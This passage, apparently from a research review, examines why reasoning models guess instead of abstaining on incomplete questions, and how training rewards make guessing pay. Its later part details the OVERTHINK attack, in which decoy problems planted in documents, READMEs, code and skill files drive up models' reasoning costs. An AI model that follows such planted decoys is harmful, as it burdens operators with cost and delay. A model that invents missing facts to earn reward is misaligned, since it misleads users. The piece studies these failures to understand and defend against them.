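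Habit is a poor explanation for the distilled Qwen's hedging, however, because the model almost never hedged on intact problems but used hedging words 38 times per response when a number was missing.

Final responses also depend strongly on whether a question is sound. When Huang and colleagues gave models intact MATH 500 problems with a prompt that didn't invite questions, at most 0.4% of responses asked for clarification, compared with 21% to 34% when a premise was missing. On intact problems from the harder Omni-MATH, the rate was 2% to 4%, and it reached 8% for one model when the prompt invited questions. These rates count only requests to the user, which are rarer than doubts in a trace. A model could still express many unfounded doubts while reasoning and drop them before it answers.

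### Whether the doubts influence the answer

Even a well-founded doubt in a trace may have no effect on the answer, because training that rewards only the final answer does not require the trace to reflect how the model arrived at it. For example, when R1 guessed the discount on Kyle's book, its trace described 25% as a standard discount, but 25% is also the figure in the complete problem. The trace does not show whether R1 reproduced the figure from its training data or chose it because it gives a price in whole dollars.

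Interrupting a trace is a more direct test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted the traces of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Their questions came from SUM, which contains competition problems made unanswerable in five ways, such as deleting a condition or making it vague. The prompt told the models not to introduce assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. When a model failed to abstain, it either invented an answer or reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens.

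Liu and colleagues cut the failed traces at paragraph breaks or at the word "wait" and asked the model for an immediate answer. At one or more of these points, the model correctly abstained in more than half of the traces that had reached no conclusion, and in a smaller but still notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. The model could therefore sometimes have abstained correctly if it had stopped reasoning earlier.

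Repeated cuts also give a model several chances to abstain by luck, so Liu and colleagues asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable. In a high percentage of the failed cases, the model gave a correct explanation at some point. However, this request reveals that the question is unanswerable, and it is easier to find a fault when told there is one than to notice it unprompted.

### Signals in the activations

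Liu and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the models. As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. If x is the list for one token and θ a list of learned weights, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable as

p = σ(θ · x)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained one probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions and used another 200 pairs to pick the best layer. To classify a new question, they averaged the probe's estimates over all the tokens so far.

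The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, exceeding 80% for most models by the end of the trace. Guessing would be right half the time on an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models internally represent whether a question is answerable, even when they do not abstain.

The result shows that activations differ between the two kinds of question, but the model's own text could explain much of the difference. By the end of a trace, the model has often written that something is missing, and its activations reflect that text. A probe could therefore reach 80% by detecting the written doubt, even if the model had no separate internal knowledge that the question was broken. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the text would help show whether the probe detects anything more. Accuracy early in the trace is more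 informative, because the model has written less by then, but it was also lower.

A model may not use a signal that a probe can read. Liu and colleagues' run-time method intervenes when the probe's estimate passes a threshold. When they asked three of the models for an immediate answer at that point, before the intervention, the models replied "I don't know" to only 25% to 48% of the SUM questions. In the earlier experiment with cut traces, models gave that reply less often and with less confidence in traces that ended in failure than in traces that ended in abstention. Liu and colleagues infer that models often recognise the problem but are not confident enough to act on it. The measurements are consistent with this, but they do not show that low confidence causes the failure.

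### Traces that never reach an answer

Liu and colleagues call a trace that reaches no conclusion within the token limit "cognitive fixation". On unanswerable SUM test questions, this was the most common outcome for their two smallest distilled models, at 55.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 53.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 36.3%. The main experiment may have used a lower limit than the 10,000 tokens used in the initial analysis. If 55.3% of the Llama model's responses had reached 10,000 tokens, the model's average response would be at least 5,530 tokens long, but the published average is 5,088.

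Some of these traces nearly loop. In one example, the problem uses an operation ⊗ without defining it. The model repeatedly starts a paragraph with the same objection and the same quotation from the problem, then continues differently each time. The continuations include questions about what the problem requires and whether the operation is associative, and a suggestion that information may be missing. That suggestion identifies the fault, but the model treats it as one possibility among several.

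Once such repetition has started, it may continue because each new token depends on the text so far, including the model's own output. A sentence that already appears several times therefore becomes a likely continuation. If the model always picks the most likely token, no random choice can break the cycle. A broken question may start the loop because each new approach leads back to the same missing fact, which returns the model to nearly the same point in the argument.

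None of the experiments described here tests that explanation. "Cognitive fixation" also includes cases where a model runs out of tokens while still trying new approaches, not just loops. Some of the SUM problems come from difficult competitions, and even their intact versions can require long traces. To isolate looping, researchers would need to count verbatim repetitions in a model's traces on broken and intact versions of the same problems, with and without randomness in how it chooses tokens.

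## What in training makes models carry on?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers in a way that gives a model a reason to answer even when it has noticed that a question is incomplete. Comparisons of models before and after reasoning training mostly support this explanation, but they also suggest that models pick up much of the habit by imitating other models.

### Why guessing never loses

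Suppose a program awards 1 for a final answer that matches the reference answer and 0 for anything else. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess matches. The expected rewards are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstain: 0

Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and better whenever the guess has any chance of matching. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. Students face the same calculation in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. If the exam deducted one mark for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would have an expected reward of p − (1 − p), so guessing would be better than abstaining only if p were above one half.

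The rule also helps explain why models point out a gap and then answer anyway. The program checks only the final answer, so writing in the trace that the discount is missing doesn't reduce the reward. Writing this instead of an answer removes any chance of a reward. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed their judge the reasoning traces as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still often ended with a confident answer.

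Training on ill-posed questions can even reward a model for inventing missing facts. If a problem loses a number or a diagram when someone copies it into a training set, the reference answer is still the one for the complete problem, so a model that guesses the missing fact correctly gets full marks. For example, R1's answer of $26 for Kyle's book would have earned a reward of 1.

### What GRPO does with a broken question

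If no response to a broken question matches the reference answer, GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, as it does whenever a whole group fails. The model might have abstained in three of its eight responses and invented an answer in the other five, but GRPO would treat all eight the same, so the model would not learn from this question that abstaining was better.

If one lucky guess in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the other responses get 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other responses gets about −0.38, including any that correctly pointed out the missing fact. If each guess has a one-in-twenty chance of matching, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one match. A broken question with this reward therefore either has no effect or encourages guessing.

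Hard but answerable questions probably matter more, because most training problems have answers. Suppose a model solves such a problem in two of eight attempts, gets it wrong in three and abstains in three. Each abstention gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as each wrong answer. Training then makes abstention less likely on hard questions, and the model may carry this over to questions that have no answer.

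### Why the traces become so long

The basic reward does not depend on the length of the trace. If 2,000 more tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 72%, the expected reward rises by 0.02. If the reward included a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the same checking would incur a penalty of 0.04, which is more than the gain. Without such a penalty, any additional check that might help is worth making, provided the model still answers before it reaches its token limit.

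Fan and colleagues suspect that the main cause of runaway reasoning is inadequate limits on length during reinforcement learning. They note that developers mostly reward accuracy and correct formatting, and that some also reward more steps or longer reasoning to encourage thoroughness. They think models can exploit these added rewards by reasoning excessively.

The lack of a penalty on length in training can explain why traces are long, but not why they are longer on broken questions than on sound ones. One hypothesis is that models learn to continue until an answer passes a check. On a sound problem, a trace that ends after a successful check is more likely to earn the reward than one that ends with the first plausible answer. In the question about Kyle's book, no price can pass a check because the text contains nothing to check it against, so the model would never reach the point where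 it has learned to stop.

This would also explain why Huang and colleagues found that responses grew little when they deleted the question itself, since a model that makes up its own goal can choose one with an answer it can check. But R1 used the word "check" less often per step on broken problems than on intact ones, which is a little surprising if it was trying to verify an answer. Neither experiment was designed to test the hypothesis.

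A wrong reference answer may create a similar trap. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model works out one answer during training but keeps switching to another. In Anthropic's example, the reference answer was wrong, so training had rewarded an answer that contradicted the model's own calculation. This resembles the hypothesis, because no answer could match both the calculation and the earlier rewards. However, the question was well posed, and one example is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

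### Abstention before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct test is to train a model with this kind of reward and measure abstention before and after. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, training four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. Models earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

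Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems, but after training it did so for only 8%. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax" and report that all four models abstained less on all three test sets. The table shows how often each model abstained after training.

| Model | Word problems | Competition problems | Factual questions |
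|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The competition problems come from SUM, which Shi and colleagues created for this research. One of the factual questions is about where all aliens are located. The models trained only on mathematics, so the drop on factual questions suggests that the habit spreads beyond the math problems that caused it.

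Shi and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction rather than a group average, as GRPO does, so the loss of abstention is not limited to GRPO. They also compared each model with itself, so differences in size or earlier training can't explain the result.

The size of the loss is less certain. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer box, so a response that asked for the missing number would have counted as a failure. Part of the drop could therefore reflect a change in how the models phrase their answers. The models also abstained on at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average at the start, so the average could not fall by more than about 20 percentage points. The reported results for Llama trained without unanswerable problems also differ. Its average is 20% to 25% in the description of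 the training curves but at or near zero in the results table. The curves may include earlier points in training, but Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One remedy is to mix unanswerable problems into the training data and reward models for abstaining on them. Abstention rose in all four models tested, which supports the idea that the reward matters, but the data and the reward changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

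### A much smaller loss in Tülu 3

Kirichenko and colleagues could compare the training stages of Tülu 3, an open family of models, because its developers released a version after each stage. The table shows the average abstention rate on the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench.

| Latest stage completed | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 49% |
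| Training on example responses | 43% | 57% |
| Training on preferences between responses | 53% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 51% | 66% |

Abstention fell in the last stage, as the derivation predicts, but only by one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues call this degradation surprising and suggest that a clear-cut reward unduly influences how models handle uncertain questions. The averages do not support a strong version of this claim, since the final models still abstained more than the base models.

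Several differences may explain why Tülu 3 lost so little compared with the models that Shi and colleagues trained. Its earlier training included examples from CoCoNot, a collection about when to decline a request, and AbstentionBench uses other questions from that collection. Its last training stage covered mathematics and also instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge also accepted caveats and requests for information, which the exact-phrase test would have missed.

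Abstention on questions with missing context, which include missing-premise questions, fell most sharply during training on example responses, a stage that uses no verifiable reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few questions with missing context. If so, a model can lose the ability to spot a missing premise before training gives it an incentive to guess.

### What the 24% figure measures

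The main result of AbstentionBench is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average. The averages for the two pairs of models show that this means 24 percentage points.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Abstention rate | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% to 46% | −20 | −30% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 32B | 71% to 43% | −28 | −39% |

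The average relative loss is about 35%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 78% to 81% in the first pair and from 75% to 80% in the second, so the training did not make the models worse in general.

However, both reasoning models learned their skills from written examples of reasoning, not from a verifiable reward. The 24 points therefore measure the effect of imitating reasoning traces, and only indirectly the effect of the reward on the model that wrote them.

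The test procedure may also have lowered the reasoning models' scores. Kirichenko and colleagues added "Final Answer:" to the end of each s1.1 trace to prompt a response, and used a similar phrase for the distilled Llama. This cue invites a definite answer, and the ordinary models did not get it. The cue probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because s1.1 and the Qwen distilled from R1 also abstained much less often than the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B on Fan and colleagues' GSM8K questions.

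Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of six newer open models from different families, again warning the models in the prompt that information might be missing. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how often they answered sound questions correctly and how often they correctly abstained on unanswerable ones. The estimated difference was 1.67 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 1.54 to 1.80). Under the usual coding, this means that the odds of success on answerable questions, relative to those on unanswerable ones, were about five times higher in the reasoning versions.

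Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this gap to reasoning training. The gap could grow without the model abstaining less often, for example if training raised its accuracy on sound questions from 60% to 80% and left its abstention rate at 70%. But they also say that the reasoning versions tended to abstain less well, so higher accuracy and worse abstention may both have contributed. The comparison shows that reasoning training improves answering more than abstaining, even when the prompt asks for abstention.

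### Giving the same model more tokens

Kirichenko and colleagues varied how long a model could reason while leaving the model itself unchanged. They interrupted s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and asked for its final answer. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems. Its abstention rate stayed about the same on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems.

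The distilled Llama showed a similar pattern on the science questions and on a set of harder mathematics questions. On the two easier sets it often stopped before 512 tokens, so raising the limit made little difference. Changing the reasoning-effort setting on OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. On the altered science questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, its abstention rate varied by no more than three percentage points across the three settings.

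The results for s1.1 are consistent with a model using additional tokens to find something to put in the answer box. They could also arise because an interrupted model has no answer yet and so abstains. Either way, the extra reasoning did not help the model abstain, which was the correct response.

### Learning the habit from 50 examples

Fan and colleagues tested whether a model could learn runaway reasoning from imitation alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's responses to their 50 bare formulas, then tested it on intact and broken GSM8K problems.

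After this training, the model wrote much longer responses to both broken and intact problems. It also wrote more on broken problems than on intact ones, which it had not done before. It abstained less often. The model had received no reward for correct answers or long traces, so a developer can introduce the habit without reinforcement learning.

There were only fifty training examples, but they total about 240,000 tokens because R1's responses to the formulas were so long. If these were the same responses Fan and colleagues scored for abstention, about 47 of them were long traces ending in an answer to an unanswerable question. The experiment shows that a model quickly learns runaway reasoning from direct demonstrations, and that the behavior transfers from formulas to word problems.

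This experiment does not show that ordinary distillation has the same effect, because developers normally use responses to problems that have answers. Training another copy of Qwen on 50 of R1's responses to well-posed problems would have been a useful control. Released distilled models do have the habit, but they also learned from far more data.

### An exception and some other explanations

Reasoning training does not always reduce abstention. On all four of Fan and colleagues' sets of broken questions, o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o.

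| Model | Formulas | Mismatched stories | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o1 | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o1-mini | 66.0% | 96.7% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| o3-mini | 76.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |

GPT-4o and o1 are not the same model before and after reasoning training, and OpenAI may have trained o1 to abstain by other means. On the broader mix of questions in AbstentionBench, o1 abstained slightly less than GPT-4o (66% against 69%). Still, o1 shows that a model can reason at length and abstain fairly often. Its responses also became much longer when a premise was removed from a GSM8K problem, so improving abstention evidently does not guarantee short traces.

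Limiting length may therefore be a separate problem from removing the incentive to guess. A penalty on tokens would encourage a model to stop sooner, but if training still rewarded a correct guess more than an abstention, the model could guess in fewer words.

Another explanation is that a model that has seen almost nothing but exam problems in training may treat every question as having an answer. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' examples, s1.1 received a multiple-choice question about how fast a ladder slides down a wall, without the ladder's length or the speed of its base. The model wrote that the length was missing and that the question might come from an exam whose original version had a figure or more details. It tried 5 metres because that is a common length in such problems, then tried to work backwards from the answer options. It wrote that it was going in circles and eventually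 chose one of the options.

This explanation is compatible with the incentive to guess. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining never earns a reward, but guessing the missing information sometimes does. The drop in abstention during Tülu 3's first stage suggests that the choice of data matters even without a reward. But exposure to exam problems in general cannot explain why reasoning models behave differently from ordinary models built on the same base, because both were trained on the same problems at the earliest stage.

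Some models may also fill in missing facts because they have learned to be helpful, and a user might prefer a rough estimate to a refusal. If training on human preferences caused this behaviour, abstention should fall at that stage, but in Tülu 3 it rose by 10 points in both model sizes. That average covers many kinds of question, so preference training could still encourage assumptions about missing numbers. Helpfulness is a poor explanation for the length of the traces, because a model could use just three sentences to state an assumed discount of 25%, calculate $26 and ask the user to confirm the discount.

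## How do decoy problems slow a model down?

A reasoning model that has learned to keep working until it has an answer may also keep working on a problem the user never asked about. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by planting decoy problems in documents that a model reads while answering a question. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and its latest version includes models from 2026. In the most extreme result, OpenAI's o1 used 46 times as many reasoning tokens as usual and still answered all 100 questions correctly.

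### Who attacks and who pays

Many chatbots and coding agents look up web pages, documents or code. The application adds this material to the model's input along with the user's question, so anyone who can edit the source can add text to that input. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell the user's request from text that someone else wrote.

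Most prompt injections aim to change what the model tells the user or does. In this attack, the answer should stay the same. Let q be the user's question, z the original document and z* the altered one, and let R be the number of reasoning tokens that the model writes. The attacker wants

R(q, z*) ≫ R(q, z)

while the final answer remains about the same. R varies between runs because models choose tokens partly at random, so the attacker tries to raise its average.

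The attacker can alter a web page, shared document, email or code repository that the application will read, but cannot change the user's question. They need to be able to send queries to the model, or to a similar one if the target is out of reach, but they don't need access to the model's internals.

The victim is usually the company that runs the application. It pays the model's provider by the token, while its users often have free accounts or flat subscriptions. Those users still get a correct answer at no extra charge, and may notice only that it took longer. Developers who pay for their own tokens bear the extra cost themselves. If the model reaches its output limit while working on the decoy, they may even pay for an incomplete or empty response.

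The attacker aims to do damage by raising the operator's costs and slowing its service, and doesn't receive any of this money. Long responses can also delay other people's requests on the same hardware.

### Why some problems take so many tokens

An attacker needs a short problem that takes a model a long time to solve. Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens three models used on six kinds of problem.

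| Kind of problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (puzzles about patterns in grids) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (common-sense questions) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
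| Quantum problems | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

Olympiad problems are much harder for people than Sudokus, yet the models spent less than half as many tokens on them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can check its steps more easily in a Sudoku. It can compare each new digit with the row, column and box, and if the digit clashes, it can return to the last position that seemed sound and try something else. A long puzzle gives it many chances to do this. In an Olympiad problem, the model may be unable to tell whether an idea is bringing it closer to a solution, so it has less to guide a long search.

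A Markov decision process, the kind of decoy used in most of the experiments, has a similar structure. It describes a set of situations, or states, the actions available in each one, and the rewards and chances of moving to another state that follow. The task is to work out how much each state is worth if one always chooses the best action:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

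Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of one state depends on the values of others, so a common method is to start with rough values and recalculate them all until they stop changing. Each calculation is simple and easy to check, but the method requires many of them.

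The explanation fits the token counts, but Kumar and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and don't test it separately. A Sudoku may require more writing than an Olympiad proof, whether or not the model checks anything. A better test would compare problems of similar length whose steps differ only in how easily a model can check them.

Other experiments also suggest that checking is only part of the explanation. In the Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, traces became shorter as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle approached the size at which models failed, although every move in that puzzle is easy to check. Missing-premise questions produce long traces even though the text contains nothing to check a guess against. However, R1's responses to GSM8K problems with a number removed averaged only about a fifth of the length of its Sudoku traces.

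A decoy is solvable, so the model can finish it and return to the user's question. The model's mistake is working on the decoy at all, though its reasoning about the problem may be entirely sound.

### Results on factual questions and stories

The largest experiment covered nine models and used the same general kind of decoy for every question. Kumar and colleagues took 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD, two collections of factual questions. The FreshQA questions came with long Wikipedia extracts, so the typical input was more than 7,000 tokens, while the SQuAD questions came with a short passage and had inputs of about 160 tokens. For most models, the planted text added 300 to 350 input tokens.

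The table shows average reasoning tokens for seven of the models.

| Model | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked | Factor | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13 | 160 | 6,120 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 560 | 2,180 | 4 | 140 | 4,900 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6 | 150 | 2,940 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 6 | 220 | 4,450 | 20 |
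| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | 140 | 2,870 | 20 |
| Mistral's reasoning model | 1,050 | 3,600 | 3 | 260 | 3,490 | 13 |

Grok's reasoning model wrote the most under attack, more than 10,000 tokens on both collections, which was 11 and 27 times its normal output. The published factors for o4-mini are 9 and 36, but its two normal averages seem to have been swapped, since the factors only make sense if the averages are switched.

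The factor of 46 for o1 is large mainly because o1 needs so few tokens for a normal SQuAD question. The attack added about 7,300 tokens on SQuAD and 6,600 on FreshQA. For o1, a decoy therefore adds a roughly fixed number of tokens, and the amplification factor depends mostly on how much reasoning the user's question would have needed without it.

The third collection, MuSR, consists of invented stories, so a model cannot answer from facts memorised in training. It has to identify a murderer, work out where a character would look for an object, or assign people to jobs. Kumar and colleagues used 150 of these stories. The attack again added 6,400 to 6,600 tokens for o1, which is 6 to 10 times its normal use. The largest factor on MuSR was 12, for o4-mini on the object task.

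R1 was a partial exception. It added about 2,600 tokens on FreshQA but no more than about 330 on any of the three MuSR tasks, so it probably ignored most of the decoys in MuSR. These averages don't show whether R1 worked briefly on every decoy or solved a few and skipped the rest.

### How well the answers held up

A language model judged the answers against the reference facts, and Kumar and colleagues corrected its mistakes by hand. They also scored whether each answer kept to the user's question or turned to the decoy problem. On FreshQA, seven of the nine models kept entirely to the question, and the other two, R1 and Mistral's model, scored 98.5% and 97%.

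Accuracy barely changed on the factual questions for most models, though Grok's fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, and the average change was a drop of about 6 percentage points. Each model seems to have received only 50 mysteries, so a 6-point drop for one model amounts to three stories and could easily be chance. A drop in eight models is harder to attribute to chance, although they all read the same stories. The claim that the attack preserves the answer is therefore well supported for simple factual questions, but less so for stories that need several steps of reasoning.

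Stronger versions of the attack had larger side effects in R1. In a separate test on 50 FreshQA questions, Kumar and colleagues refined the decoys and fitted them to the document. R1's reasoning rose to about 12,800 tokens, or 23 times its normal use, while its accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and its score for keeping to the question fell from 100% to 80%. GPT-5 reached 15,500 tokens with no loss of accuracy, and its score for keeping to the question was 90%. The published factor for GPT-5 is 27.7, which is based on a normal average of 560 tokens, but the results table gives 640, which would make the factor about 24.

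Lowering o1's reasoning effort did not prevent the attack. The attack raised its reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens at low effort, and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. Under attack, o1 used about half as many tokens at low effort as at high effort, but this was a slightly larger multiple of its normal usage (about 14 times, versus 13).

### Transfer to other models, and images

An attacker may not be able to test a decoy on the model they want to slow down. Kumar and colleagues therefore developed decoys on one model and tried them on another.

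| Developed on | Factor on o1 | Factor on o1-mini | Factor on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

Decoys developed on R1, whose weights anyone can download, multiplied o1's reasoning by 11.4, so keeping a model private or limiting access to it would only partly protect it. Decoys developed on R1 or o1 transferred less well to o1-mini, and those developed on o1-mini transferred less well to o1 but not to R1. All three models date from 2024 or January 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how well a decoy developed on an old model would work on one from 2026.

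The effect was smaller with images. Kumar and colleagues asked models simple questions about the subjects of 15 ordinary pictures, of things like fruit and animals, and 15 pictures with distracting details. The distracting details increased reasoning from 900 to 2,000 tokens in GPT-5, from 1,200 to 1,800 in Claude Sonnet 5, and from 1,400 to 3,800 in Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some of these details were related to the subject, so a model could reasonably have considered them, which makes the image test a less clear case of a decoy than the planted mathematics.

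### Coding agents

A coding agent reads files, writes programs and runs them, often in many steps. Kumar and colleagues built 90 small tasks, such as programming a blackjack game, each with an ordinary version and an altered version containing a decoy. They put the decoy in a README file (the introduction to a code repository) in 30 tasks, in the code itself in another 30, and in a skill file in the remaining 30. A skill file contains instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of job.

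They tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. Every agent passed all the unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works) both with and without the attack.

| Agent | Reasoning, normal | README | Code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 186 | 729 (3.9×) | 752 (4.0×) | 795 (4.3×) |
| Claude Code | 225 | 319 (1.4×) | 253 (1.1×) | 622 (2.8×) |
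| OpenCode | 722 | 8,716 (12.1×) | 7,269 (10.1×) | 9,175 (12.7×) |

The abstract of *OVERTHINK* gives a maximum of 17 times for coding agents, but the highest factor in the detailed results is 12.7, which the introduction and conclusion also give, so the lower figure is safer to use.

Kumar and colleagues infer from the reasoning tokens that Claude Code is more robust than the other agents, but its other output makes this doubtful. The agents sometimes wrote additional programs to solve the decoy, which count as output rather than reasoning. With a decoy in the skill file, Claude Code's output rose about fourfold, from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, and Codex's rose from 2,657 to 9,929. OpenCode produced only 389 output tokens besides its reasoning under the same attack.

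The decoy in the skill file made each agent use between 7,000 and 9,000 extra tokens in total. The agents differed mainly in whether they worked through the problem in the reasoning trace or wrote a program for it. But Claude Code does look more resistant when the decoy is in the code, where its output roughly doubled while Codex's almost tripled.

A user may also notice these additional programs. For example, a developer who asked for a card game may find unrelated files in the project. In a chatbot with a hidden reasoning trace, the same work would leave no such evidence.

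The tasks were short, and a real programming session can use far more tokens. A decoy that adds about 8,000 tokens once will hardly matter in a session that uses a million. It would matter more if the agent reread the altered file and repeated the work, but the experiment does not measure how often this happens in long sessions.

### What an attack costs

GPT-5's results on SQuAD give a simple example. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5*, lists prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At the output price, 150 reasoning tokens cost 0.15 cents and 2,940 cost 2.9 cents. Users also pay for the input and the visible answer. The table shows the cost of one question in cents.

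| | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Reasoning | 0.15 | 2.94 | 0.56 | 3.61 |
| Visible answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.19 | 3.02 | 1.54 | 4.64 |

On SQuAD, the total cost rises about 16-fold. On FreshQA, reasoning rises more than sixfold but the total cost only triples, because the application already pays nearly a cent for the model to read the long extract. The amplification factor for reasoning tokens therefore overstates the increase in the bill, especially for applications that read long documents.

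The damage also depends on how many questions lead the model to the altered source. If an application answered a million SQuAD-like questions a day and every one led to a decoy, it would pay about $28,000 more per day. If only one in a thousand did, it would pay $28 more. A decoy on an obscure page would hardly affect a large company, but one in a popular reference page or a widely used code library could be expensive.

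The cost per task is higher for coding agents. OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists GPT-5.4 at $15 per million output tokens, so the roughly 7,300 extra output tokens that Codex wrote under the skill-file attack would cost about 11 cents.

Users who don't pay for the extra tokens would still wait longer for a response. If GPT-5 generated 100 tokens per second, for example, its 2,790 additional tokens on a SQuAD question would add about 28 seconds to a response that normally takes about two.

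### Are newer models more vulnerable?

Kumar and colleagues claim that newer models are more vulnerable to the attack, based on how many reasoning tokens successive models used when attacked. OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) used 2,180 tokens, and GPT-5 (August 2025) used about 3,600. They report this as an increase of 1.3 times, but their numbers give 1.65. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) used 1,710 tokens, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900, which is their headline increase of 2.3 times.

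These figures measure total reasoning under attack, so a model that normally reasons more will have a higher figure even if the decoy has the same relative effect. Claude 3.7 normally used 340 tokens on FreshQA, so its amplification factor was 5. Kumar and colleagues do not give a normal average for Fable 5 in this comparison. If it was about 780 tokens, the factor would also be 5, and Fable 5 would be no more vulnerable than Claude 3.7 in relative terms.

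OpenAI's GPT-5 had a higher amplification factor than o3-mini on some question sets and a lower one on others. The published figures for the two models match the FreshQA results, where the factor was 4 for o3-mini and 6 for GPT-5. On SQuAD, GPT-5 used fewer tokens under attack than o3-mini, and its factor was 20, compared with 35. GPT-5's factor was higher on two of the three MuSR tasks and lower on the third, the murder mysteries.

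The choice of models also matters. o3-mini was a small, cheap model and GPT-5 was a flagship, so they differ in size as well as age. o1 is older than both and used 7,150 tokens on the attacked FreshQA questions, about twice as many as GPT-5. Comparing o1 with GPT-5 would suggest that OpenAI's models have become more resistant.

The price comparison has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues write that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much per token as Claude 3.7, with prices of $50 and $3 per million, but this compares Fable 5's output price with Claude 3.7's input price. Claude 3.7's output, including reasoning, cost $15 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Fable 5 launched at $10 for input and $50 for output, so both prices were about 3.3 times those of Claude 3.7.

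With the correct prices, the reasoning for one attacked FreshQA question costs 2.6 cents on Claude 3.7 and 19.5 cents on Fable 5, about 7.6 times as much. Multiplying the token and price increases that Kumar and colleagues give would put the ratio at about 38. Their practical warning is still partly justified, because an operator that moves to a more capable and expensive model can lose more money to the same decoy, but this is a weaker claim than that the newer model is easier to fool.

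Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists output at $40 per million tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. At the lower price, a trace of 3,900 tokens would cost 15.6 cents.

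## What other inputs force long reasoning?

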